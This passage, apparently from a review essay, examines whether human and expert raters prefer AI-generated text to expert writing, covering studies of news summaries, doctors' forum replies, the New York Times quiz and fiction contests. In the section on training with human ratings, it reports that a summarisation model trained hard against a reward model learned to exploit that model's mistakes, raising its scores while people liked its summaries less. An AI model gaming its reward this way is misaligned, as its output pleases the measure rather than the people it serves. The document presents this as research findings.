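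The raters may have been right to prefer the clearer text. Many of the prompts asked for clearer writing, and a hurried researcher's paragraph can often be improved. But GPT-3.5 often removed references to other work when paraphrasing, which makes a passage easier to read but less useful to a specialist who wants to follow up a claim. Miletić and Falk call the study a pilot, and it used a model that is now old.

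### Opinions with and without a model's help

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared texts from the same people with and without a model's help. In it, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph for each, based on the writer's own paragraph, a list of their reasons or just a numerical rating of how much they agreed. Writers could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

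About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which a model had helped write. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer, 23.4 points more informative and 7.8 points more confident. They also thought the writers were better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. The same people had written the assisted and unassisted paragraphs, so these impressions came from the wording and arguments.

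Part of the difference came from new content. A model given only a number had to invent the writer's reasons, which could make a paragraph more informative. But readers' impressions also changed when the model only rewrote the full paragraph. The average change across 20 scales was 4.8 points for these rewrites, compared with 10.5 when the model had only the number.

The writers were ordinary adults, and experts might gain less from a model's help. With assistance, people whose own paragraphs had sounded unconfident seemed 18.3 points more confident, while those who already sounded confident gained 2.6 points. If the same holds for other qualities, a model has a much smaller advantage over experts who write well than over those who write awkwardly.

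### How training on ratings strengthens the effect

Training on human ratings teaches chat models to write what raters like. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described an early and influential version of the method, which they used at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit:

1. Labelers see a post with two summaries and choose the better one.
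2. The researchers train a *reward model*, which gives each summary a score *r*, to predict these choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its summaries get higher scores, with a penalty if it moves too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model estimates the probability that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises as A's lead grows. The formula has no separate term for truth. If labelers give half their weight to ease, the reward model learns to do the same, and a point of ease earns the language model as much as a point of quality. Training will then mostly improve ease if ease is cheaper to improve. An expert who writes for colleagues has had no such training, and the colleagues may care much more about quality than the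 raters do.

Labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to the human references, which were summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They preferred summaries from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the references. Length added about five points to the result for the larger trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this, labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

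Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. They had people improve summaries with small edits and then tested whether others preferred the new versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A language model trained on these scores can therefore learn to write longer summaries than people want.

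Most of the models' lead over the references nevertheless looks real. The labelers could check a summary against a short post, and Stiennon and colleagues had trained them carefully because labelers in an earlier project had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were poor. These labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The trained models' summaries improved most on coverage. The reward model was also sensitive to meaning. In 97.2% of cases, it scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped.

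Training could mislead people only up to a point. When Stiennon and colleagues heavily trained a language model to score well on an earlier reward model, the scores kept rising but labelers liked the summaries less and less. The language model had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model that people didn't make.

Hosking and colleagues found that, for the same overall quality, raters judged Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, more assertive than the other models. This is weak evidence that the training affected its tone, because the models also differed in many other ways, and the researchers call it preliminary.

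Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted paragraphs made writers' political views seem more extreme, which most writers said they didn't want. They tested whether developers could remove this effect and still keep users happy. Warning writers about such effects didn't make them edit more or choose the generated paragraph less often, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the effect. The researchers then trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to select paragraphs that changed the writer's apparent position less. This reduced the effect, but writers accepted these paragraphs less often. Writers apparently liked some of the features that distorted how their views came across, so a developer who trains only on users' choices would tend to strengthen those features.

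### Ease is also a merit

A preference for easy writing can be reasonable, because clear text lets readers spend their limited time on the subject instead of on working out what the sentences mean. The preference for SumTime's wording in marine forecasts is an example.

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, suggest that it may be rational to use ease of reading as a guide to truth. People process familiar statements more easily, so if most of the statements they encounter are true, the ones that feel easy will be true more often than the rest. Clear writing can also be a sign that a human author understands the subject. Both connections are weaker in generated text, because a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one.

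With the weighting model, we can say when a preference for ease is a mistake. A rater with w = 0.5 and no halo effect knows that the expert's text is more accurate and still chooses the generated one. That may be a sensible choice for someone who wants a quick introduction to a subject, but a doctor choosing between two summaries of a drug's side effects should probably give accuracy more weight.

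A rater with w = 0.8 cares mostly about quality and would choose the expert's text if she could see both texts accurately. But if 30% of the quality she perceives comes from ease, she scores the expert's text at 6.2 and the generated one at 6.9, so she chooses it. This is a mistake by her own standards, and she would change her mind if someone showed her the errors.

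## The view that the comparisons are unfair to experts

A comparison shows that a model writes better than experts only if the reference is what an expert would write given the same question, the same intended reader, a similar length and enough time. References often don't meet this condition, because commissioning new text is slow and expensive, so researchers tend to use existing human texts. For instance, the chess players who annotated their games for a forum were not trying to explain single moves to strangers. Raters who prefer the generated text in such a comparison may be right that it is better, but their preference is weak evidence of how well an expert could have done the same task.

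### News summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared the same model's summaries with two sets of human summaries. The first set came from two collections that researchers often used to test summarising programs. One contains the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, and the other, called XSum, contains the bold sentences that open BBC news articles. The highlights and opening sentences were both meant for people who had the rest of the article in front of them.

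Zhang and colleagues took 100 articles from each collection and had crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rate the references and ten language models' summaries. Three workers judged whether each summary was *faithful*, meaning that it agreed with the article, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The best model was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It scored 0.98 for faithfulness and the references scored 0.64, where 1 means that raters found every summary faithful.

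The BBC references scored lowest, at 0.37. The makers of that collection had cut the opening sentence from each article to use as the summary, so a fact that appeared only there probably had no support in the remaining text. The problem with the CNN and Daily Mail highlights was that nobody had written them as a paragraph. One began "Rare tote is so exclusive" and didn't name Hermès, the handbag's maker, until its last sentence. When Zhang and colleagues put five BBC references into the prompt as examples, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

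The researchers then commissioned better references. They used Upwork to hire six freelancers who had written blog posts, product descriptions or similar texts and had done well on five trial articles. The freelancers summarised 100 of the news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. Each summary paid $4 and took roughly 12 to 15 minutes. Instruct Davinci had the same target length, but it tended to exceed the length requested, so the researchers asked it for 25 words and got about 50.

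| | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References from the collections | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model's lead in faithfulness shrank from 0.34 to 0.05, although the model had not changed. In another test, six people compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. Overall, they liked the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally well. They hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), because some consistently preferred the model and others the freelancers. One of the six had also written summaries for the study. Like the other freelancers, this writer paraphrased a great deal, while the model copied much longer stretches of the articles, yet the writer chose the model's summaries 57% of the time.

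The tie is dated, since it involved a model from 2022. The writers were also general freelancers, and an experienced news editor might have beaten them. But the experiment shows how much the result depends on the reference text. The researchers could have announced a clear win over human writers if they had compared the model only with the highlights and opening sentences, but it tied with the commissioned summaries.

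### Code review comments

A text that a professional wrote well for one purpose can also be a poor reference for another. In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change and comment on it before it becomes part of the program. Researchers who want to automate code review collect these comments from open-source projects and use them as references. In *DeepCRCEval*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 100 comments from each of two widely used collections. They drew up nine criteria from earlier research and interviews with seven developers, and five master's and doctoral students scored the comments on each criterion from 1 to 10.

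The comments averaged about 9 for both readability and brevity, and did fairly well on completeness. On each of the other six criteria, including relevance and practical advice, 31% to 64% of the comments in each collection scored below 6, which Lu and colleagues count as poor. Explanations of the problem were especially weak, averaging 4.7 in one collection and 5.2 in the other. Lu and colleagues concluded that fewer than 10% of the comments were good enough to use as references for automation.

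Two of their examples of unsuitable comments are "why do we need this" and "remove this line". Between colleagues, either could be useful. The question might start a discussion, and a programmer who doesn't see why a line should go can ask. Another reviewer referred to an earlier conversation, which only the people involved would remember. The automatic reviewers in this research comment once and cannot answer questions, so they have to give the problem, the reason and a possible fix at once.

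A human reviewer therefore has a different task, for which a three-word comment may be good professional writing. The students scored the comments by what an automatic reviewer should produce, and the programmers who received them might have scored them higher. Lu and colleagues did not ask raters to choose between these comments and generated ones, but a rater from outside the project who saw "remove this line" next to a full explanation would almost certainly choose the explanation.

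### Doctors' replies on Reddit

Limited time and a casual setting probably affected the physicians' replies in a medical study that several later researchers have used as a starting point. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer the public's medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are health professionals. The researchers compared a physician's first reply to each question with a reply from the version of ChatGPT available in December 2022.

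Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without knowing which came from the physician. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. By their average scores, 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. For empathy, 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three sentences that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye, and could call Poison Control. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, explained how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, and listed symptoms that would need medical attention. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply, although only the physician mentioned Poison Control.

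Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had research assistants examine 65 of the pairs without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 3 for how hurried a reply seemed, the physicians' replies averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11, the largest difference of the 13 features coded. A short reply can easily seem hurried, so the scores don't show how long the physicians spent. But the scores fit the idea that volunteers on a public forum write quick pointers rather than the careful advice they might give their own patients.

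In 12 of the 195 cases, the physician also treated the exchange as the start of a conversation and asked for more information. This is normal in a consultation but can look like a failure to answer when raters see only one reply. Ruben and colleagues left these cases out of their study. But 12 cases are too few to explain much of ChatGPT's lead, and Ayers and colleagues got nearly identical results when they included the physicians' follow-up replies.

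Ayers and colleagues acknowledged several other weaknesses. The judges were also coauthors, did not check the replies separately for accuracy or invented information, and may have mistaken length for empathy. Judges still preferred ChatGPT in 62.0% of evaluations involving the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. Short replies therefore seem to account for part of ChatGPT's lead, but even the longest ones were forum posts by volunteers.

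Physicians did far better in a study of careful professional advice. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 medication questions that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each answer and a senior physician approves it, which typically takes 30 to 120 minutes. Three physicians compared these answers with ones from GPT-3.5, the same generation of ChatGPT as in the Reddit study, and preferred the centre's answers in 97% to 100% of cases.

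The centre's experts won even though the chatbot again wrote much more, with a median of 186 words per answer to their 77. Besides the experts' careful work, the result may reflect the difficulty of the questions, which were in German, used medical abbreviations and concerned complicated cases. The chatbot made serious mistakes, such as describing the insulin product Actrapid as a painkiller. The evaluators also recognised its answers almost every time, so the evaluation was not really blind.

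Researchers still use Reddit replies as references. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compares physicians' Reddit replies with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings in nine of ten areas. The newer models may well be better at medicine than the old ChatGPT, but Reddit replies are too weak a reference to show whether the models can match a physician who takes the time to write a full answer.

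### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, the New York Times published a quiz in which readers saw five pairs of short passages, one by a human author and one by a model, and chose the one they thought read better. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI passages. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin, so the comparison can't be called unfair for using weak writers.

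Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objects that a model chose the human passages and that some of them are not especially good. Leddy quotes the newspaper's explanation that it had asked AI to pick a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. According to the online essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, the model was Claude Opus 4.5, and it had access to the human passage as it wrote. Leddy also objects that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the passages immediately. That recognition might help the human author, although weak passages would help the model.

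McCarthy and Claude also wrote for different readers. McCarthy's passage comes from *Blood Meridian*, a novel whose readers have had time to get used to its characters and style. Claude wrote for people who would read only that passage. Even so, readers split evenly between the two. FlowingData, a website about data and graphics, noted that such short passages do not require sustained coherence, and expected longer ones to favour human writers for now. Mauk asks in *a simple question about ai and art* why nearly all attempts to show that AI can write literature rely on short excerpts. The quiz does not show whether longer texts would change the result, and neither critic tested them.

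Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but accepts that most people probably do find well-prompted AI writing easier to like. One reader of the essay compared the quiz with an experiment by the literary critic I. A. Richards, who in the 1920s gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and call the difficult ones incoherent, but unlike the quiz takers, they had whole works to judge.

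Having many participants does not solve these problems, because they all judged the same five pairs. If the 54% is an average across the pairs, replacing one pair with another on which the model did 20 percentage points worse would lower the result to 50%.

### Raters who know or guess the source

Raters may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues tested this in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024). They took human-written Wikipedia introductions, news highlights and persuasive paragraphs, and had GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model write competing versions of similar length. Crowd workers made 16,200 judgments, comparing the texts with no source labels, with true labels, or with the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped. The table gives the share of judgments that favoured the text a person had really written.

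| | Source hidden | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

When raters saw labels, they mostly chose whichever text they believed a person had written. Showing the source therefore gives the expert an unfair advantage over the model. When the source was hidden, the human text came closest to a tie for the introductions and paragraphs and did worst for the news summaries. The human-written summaries were highlights from sites such as CNN and the Daily Mail, the kind that Zhang and colleagues had found to be poor.

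Hiding the source doesn't stop raters from guessing it. Read argues that blind comparisons may measure these guesses, because raters want to prefer human writing and so choose the text they think is human. If they assume that smooth prose is human and difficult prose is artificial, the expert loses because raters misidentified the author. Read cites a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, whose participants identified the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance.

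Zhu and colleagues' results don't fit this argument well. They asked workers in the blind condition to guess which text a human had written before choosing the better one. For news summaries, 56.9% of the guesses were right, so if workers chose the text they thought was human, they should have chosen the human summaries more often. Instead, they preferred the generated ones 55% of the time.

The argument may apply better to experienced raters, who can often recognise generated text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that 19 people who worked with language models identified the source correctly in 87.6% of cases on average across nine languages. These raters preferred human and generated text about equally often overall, but tended to favour generated text when they could not tell where it came from. Removing the labels does not guarantee a blind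 test for raters like these, and some of their votes for the human text may reflect a bias against AI.

Labels also matter less when the texts differ more. Ruben and colleagues showed 1,454 people in the United States one reply each from the Reddit medical study, and told them, truly or falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. On a 1-to-5 scale, replies scored about 0.3 points higher for empathy when people thought a physician had written them. ChatGPT's replies scored about a point higher than the physicians', whichever label they carried. Even people who knew the true source gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 3.30 for empathy and the physicians' 2.58. They also rated ChatGPT's replies higher for quality, so a wrong guess about authorship cannot explain its lead in that case.

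### Stories rated separately and side by side

Scores can also be unfair to human writers when raters have nothing to compare a text with. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) collected ratings of stories written for 200 prompts from a Reddit forum. Forum members wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model trained for the task, wrote the others. The researchers cut every story to at most 150 words, and crowd workers scored each one from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how much they liked it.

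GPT-2's stories often wandered away from the prompt, but workers who saw only these stories rated their relevance at 3.44 on average. Three other groups, who saw only human stories, gave average relevance ratings between 3.46 and 3.71. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, the human stories averaged 3.49 for relevance and GPT-2's only 2.70. The gap in coherence also became clear, with human stories averaging 3.83 and GPT-2's 3.39.

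Seeing the human-written story apparently reminded workers what a good answer to the prompt looked like. Without it, workers who read one incoherent story after another may have lowered their standards. A study that gives expert texts to one group of raters and generated texts to another can therefore hide an advantage that the experts have.

Many workers also didn't read carefully. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four scores. Three English teachers, by contrast, gave the human stories clearly higher relevance scores than GPT-2's (3.82 against 2.54), even though they rated the two sets a week apart. They said they needed to read 10 to 20 stories before they could score consistently, and most crowd workers had rated only one or two. GPT-2 wrote poorly by today's standards, so these gaps don't apply to newer models,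 but raters of newer texts still need a standard of comparison.

### References written for the task

Unfair references can't be the whole explanation, because experts don't always win even when researchers commission suitable texts from them. The experts in the OpenScholar study wrote answers for the comparison and spent almost an hour on each, yet judges preferred the generated answers more often. The freelancers in Zhang and colleagues' study had a clear brief and plenty of time to write 50 words, but they only tied with a model that is now very old.

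Studies that didn't use doctors' Reddit replies have had mixed results. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, blinded volunteers without medical training preferred a chatbot's answers about an enlarged prostate to those written by urologists. Specialists rated the two equally accurate, though they often disagreed with one another. There were only five volunteers, and they tended to score longer answers higher. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* reports a near tie on questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Evaluators chose ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time and rated 69.4% of the doctors' answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% in the Reddit study. The raters and questions were different, but the size of the gap suggests that the Reddit replies were a poor sample of what doctors can write.

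Better expert-written references eliminate some of the most one-sided wins for generated text, but raters still do not reliably prefer the expert's version. Defenders of the experts can reply that even a commissioned text may have been written to an unsuitable brief. An expert who knows that judges will reward detail might write more, and one who earns $4 for a summary has little reason to polish it. This is a good reason to test different briefs, but until someone does, it is not enough to dismiss results such as the preference for OpenScholar's answers.

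A reference can also be a poor sample of expert writing and still be the right comparison for a practical decision. Someone who posts a question on r/AskDocs will get a volunteer's short reply, if anyone answers at all, rather than an answer that a team of specialists spent an hour writing. For that person, the Reddit study compared the two options that were available.

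## Do expert judges share the preference?

Lay raters might prefer generated text because they miss its faults, or because they value qualities that experts don't. If expert judges read the same texts and prefer the human ones, one of these explanations is probably right. If they also prefer the generated texts, a lack of training can't explain the preference. Few researchers have shown the same texts to both groups, and most of those who did used fiction.

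### Lay readers of poems

In Porter and Machery's 2024 poetry study, participants did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a person or AI had written a poem. Nature Asia reports that in another experiment from the study, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and a third nothing. Participants who believed that AI had written the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities, whoever the real author was. The group told nothing rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, which were by well-known poets.

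According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, Porter and Machery's best guess is that the AI poems appeal more because they are fairly easy to understand. They also suggest that people expect to prefer human poems, and so mistake the poem they find easier for the human one.

The experiment had no panel of poets or critics, so it can't show whether trained readers would have disagreed. The computer scientist Ernest Davis did disagree, in a reply to the study titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). But he knew which poems ChatGPT had written, and his field isn't literature. The poems also came from a version of ChatGPT that is now very old.

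### Lay readers of short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested fiction on a larger group. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes the experiment. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told readers that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely.

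Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. They rated an AI story a further 3% higher when they believed a person had written it. The label therefore seems to have mattered less than the story itself, and both effects were small. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers thought were human.

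In comments quoted in a forum thread started by naught101, Weisberg suggested that one reason is that AI writing tends to be clearer and more direct. The AI stories in the experiment usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer the meaning from what the characters said and did.

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 generated stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that these stories over-explained their themes and kept to tidy, single-threaded plots. Human stories moved around more in time and made the main characters' choices more morally ambiguous. The researchers regard the AI stories' traits as weaknesses, although Weisberg's readers may have liked the stories because of them.

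Sears and Weisberg's experiment used only three stories of each kind, so one weak human story could have produced much of the difference. They also didn't use expert judges, but they did ask another 905 adults to read one story of each kind and guess which was human. Their preprint, *Bot or not*, reports that self-described experts on AI guessed better, while self-described experts on fiction did not. Reading a lot of fiction may therefore not be enough to make someone an expert judge of generated stories. But the task only tested whether these readers could recognise AI writing, not whether they liked it.

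### Language errors in Italian stories

Training can help a judge notice faults that other readers overlook. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library in northern Italy. Alberto Moravia, a leading Italian novelist of the twentieth century, wrote one, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two, imitating its plot and style. The readers didn't know that AI was involved. On average, they scored the generated stories 7.42 and 7.33 out of 10 and Moravia's 6.83, although with so few readers, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

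Farrell had already used the same stories in experiments with professional translators and translation students. Those experiments revealed grammatical errors in the generated stories, along with words and constructions that seemed to come from English. None of the library readers mentioned either. Farrell suggests that translators focus on the language while casual readers focus on the content and emotion. The tasks also differed. He had asked the translators to find the AI text, which would naturally make them look harder at the grammar, but he asked the library readers only how much they liked each story.

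Some of the library readers did notice other faults in the generated stories, calling them clichéd, predictable or preachy. Experts make the same complaints. One reader, who taught French at a university and often checked students' work for AI use, correctly identified both generated stories and still gave them a 5 and a 7.

The translators' attention to language didn't make them good at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a story. Of the 69 professionals, almost as many got the stories exactly the wrong way round as got them right. An expert can therefore see real errors in a machine-generated text and still think a person wrote it.

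### Five-sentence stories before two kinds of judge

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) directly compared lay and trained judges in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and to avoid the obvious plot. The human writers were crowd workers, so the experiment includes no expert writing.

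The researchers had 431 stories after removing those that were too short or too long. Two graduate students in psychology with experience of creative writing rated all of them for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Ninety-six people without such experience rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. None of the raters knew which stories came from models.

The lay raters found the models' stories more creative than the people's. The trained judges' ratings tended instead to agree with a set of automatic measures, on which the models scored lower than the people for novelty, surprise and diversity. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that the complexity of the language, such as the number of words, best predicted the lay ratings, while the complexity of the meaning best predicted the trained judges' ratings. The trained judges were also much better at recognising which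 stories the models had written. Three LLM judges agreed with the lay raters.

This looks like good evidence that lay raters mistake long, elaborate writing for creativity. But the automatic measures can't settle who was right. Novelty, for example, depends on *D*, the average distance in meaning between a story's main words:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a story whose words are unusually close in meaning can score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart. Trained judges whose ratings agree with such measures may be responding to a real feature of the stories, but a high score doesn't prove that a story is original.

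Each trained judge also read all 431 stories, while the lay raters averaged about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. Anyone who reads hundreds of these stories will probably start to find the models' stories unoriginal, even without training, but a lay rater who sees the phrase once has no reason to object to it. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how much they read rather than from their training, and some may come from personal taste, since there were only two trained judges.

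### Imitations of 50 authors

The fullest evidence comes from a contest in which the expert writers were also the expert judges. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appear to report on the same contest, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

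The researchers recruited 28 writers aged 25 to 35. All but one had completed or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in writing at a leading American programme. Almost all had published fiction in well-regarded literary magazines, and some had book contracts with major publishers.

The researchers also chose 50 authors known for their style, such as Ottessa Moshfegh. The writers and three models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then wrote passages of up to 450 words in these authors' styles. At first the models received only the same instructions as the writers. In a second version, the researchers *fine-tuned* ChatGPT by continuing its training on each author's complete works.

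Judges read a human-written passage and a generated one side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose the one with better writing and the one closer to the author's style, and explained each choice in a few sentences. The expert judges were the same 28 people who had written the human passages. The earlier paper also used 516 college-educated general readers, and the later one reports on 131 lay judges.

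With prompting alone, the expert judges preferred the human passages in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI passages. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passages in 62% of cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the results for both groups as odds ratios. A value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage, and a value below 1 that they favoured the human one. The table adds the win rate that each value would imply if it were a simple ratio of AI choices to human choices:

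win rate = odds ratio / (1 + odds ratio)

| | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closeness to style | 0.16 (14%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted models, quality of writing | 0.13 (12%) | 1.82 (65%) |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, closeness to style | 8.16 (89%) | 16.65 (94%) |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, quality of writing | 1.87 (65%) | 5.42 (84%) |

These win rates are approximate because the odds ratios come from a statistical model rather than a simple count. For example, when MFA readers judged the prompted passages on quality, the table implies that they chose the AI text 12% of the time, while the later paper's count implies 17.3%.

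The general readers didn't think the prompted models imitated the authors any better or worse than the human writers did. They still preferred the AI passages for quality, so they must have liked something other than the imitation. Their explanations in the later paper suggest that they liked the flow, organisation and clarity, which they wrote about most. They often said that a passage was easier to follow, and they also mentioned its emotional effect, but without explaining how the passage produced it. The expert judges discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and whether these served the passage's meaning.

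Fine-tuning made the passages more attractive to both groups, so the general readers apparently noticed an improvement too, and the results don't show that lay readers can't tell good writing from bad. The improvement mattered more to the MFA readers, whose odds of choosing the AI passage for quality rose by a factor of about 14, compared with about 3 for the general readers. The general readers already liked the prompted passages, whereas the experts objected strongly to something that fine-tuning removed.

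### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' choices

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through leading AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. The detectors flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause, indicated that fine-tuning helped by removing quirks typical of AI writing that had counted against the prompted passages.

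The experts may have disliked these quirks because they are bad writing, or because they recognised them as signs that a machine had written the passage. Chakrabarty and others had earlier found that generated text was full of clichés, purple prose and unnecessary explanation, which a trained writer would mark down in a student's story too. But raters in other experiments changed their choices when they believed they knew the source, and the trained judges in the five-sentence story experiment were good at recognising generated text. So although the comparison with prompted models was designed to be blind, the experts may have been able to tell which passages were generated. The mediation analysis can't separate the two explanations, because the same cliché can be a fault and also reveal that a machine wrote the passage.

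The fine-tuned passages are a fairer test because they contained few such clues. In interviews afterwards, writers said they were shocked to learn that AI had produced passages they had preferred, so they had evidently not recognised them as machine-generated. The experts favoured AI in this test, as the lay readers did, but by a smaller margin.

Even so, the task suited the model, which had trained on everything an author had published and then had to write a short passage in that author's style. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention that American writing programmes have long told their students to find their own voice, so these writers had to put aside what their training had most encouraged. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a distinctive author in a few hundred words better than a talented young writer can, but not that it would win if the writers had chosen their own subjects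 and styles, or that it could write a good novel.

Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median cost of $81 per author, which Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated was 99.7% less than a writer would typically earn. That cost excludes the work of turning the model's output into publishable prose. But most chatbot users haven't trained a model on an author's collected works, so the prompted passages are closer to the generated fiction that people ordinarily read.

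### How the writers explained their choices

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages AI had produced. Some writers began to question their criteria for good writing. Others looked for technical explanations of how a model could do so well, or compared its way of working with a human writer's. Many said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their professional judgment.

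Some of the writers also changed their minds about what writing is for, putting less emphasis on the quality of the finished text and more on the process and intention behind it. A person can reasonably value a story because someone meant it, and Weisberg argues that people write to express themselves and to reflect, whatever the quality of the result. But blind judges can't apply this standard, because it depends on who wrote the text. When these writers preferred the AI passages, they were judging the words on the page, and they couldn't later point to a fault they had overlooked.

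The interviews also make it harder to treat expert taste as a fixed standard. If an expert's criteria change after learning who wrote each text, the same expert might later favour the other one. The blind choices in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study are better evidence of what the writers liked in the passages than anything the writers said after learning who wrote them.

### Professional judges outside fiction

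In other fields, professional judges have preferred expert writing in some studies and machine-generated text in others. The financial experts in *Beyond Turing Test* preferred analysts' texts while amateurs preferred GPT-4's, the same split as in the contest with prompted models. OpenScholar's expert judges, however, chose generated answers more often than answers written by fellow researchers.

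In medicine, the judges' training can make little difference. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' Reddit replies, and so did the lay readers recruited by Ruben and colleagues. But physicians preferred the Hannover drug information centre's careful answers to those from the same generation of ChatGPT.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because anyone can recognize warmth and thoroughness. Professionals judge better than lay raters mainly when the texts contain mistakes that only a professional would notice, as ChatGPT's answers to the Hannover questions did.

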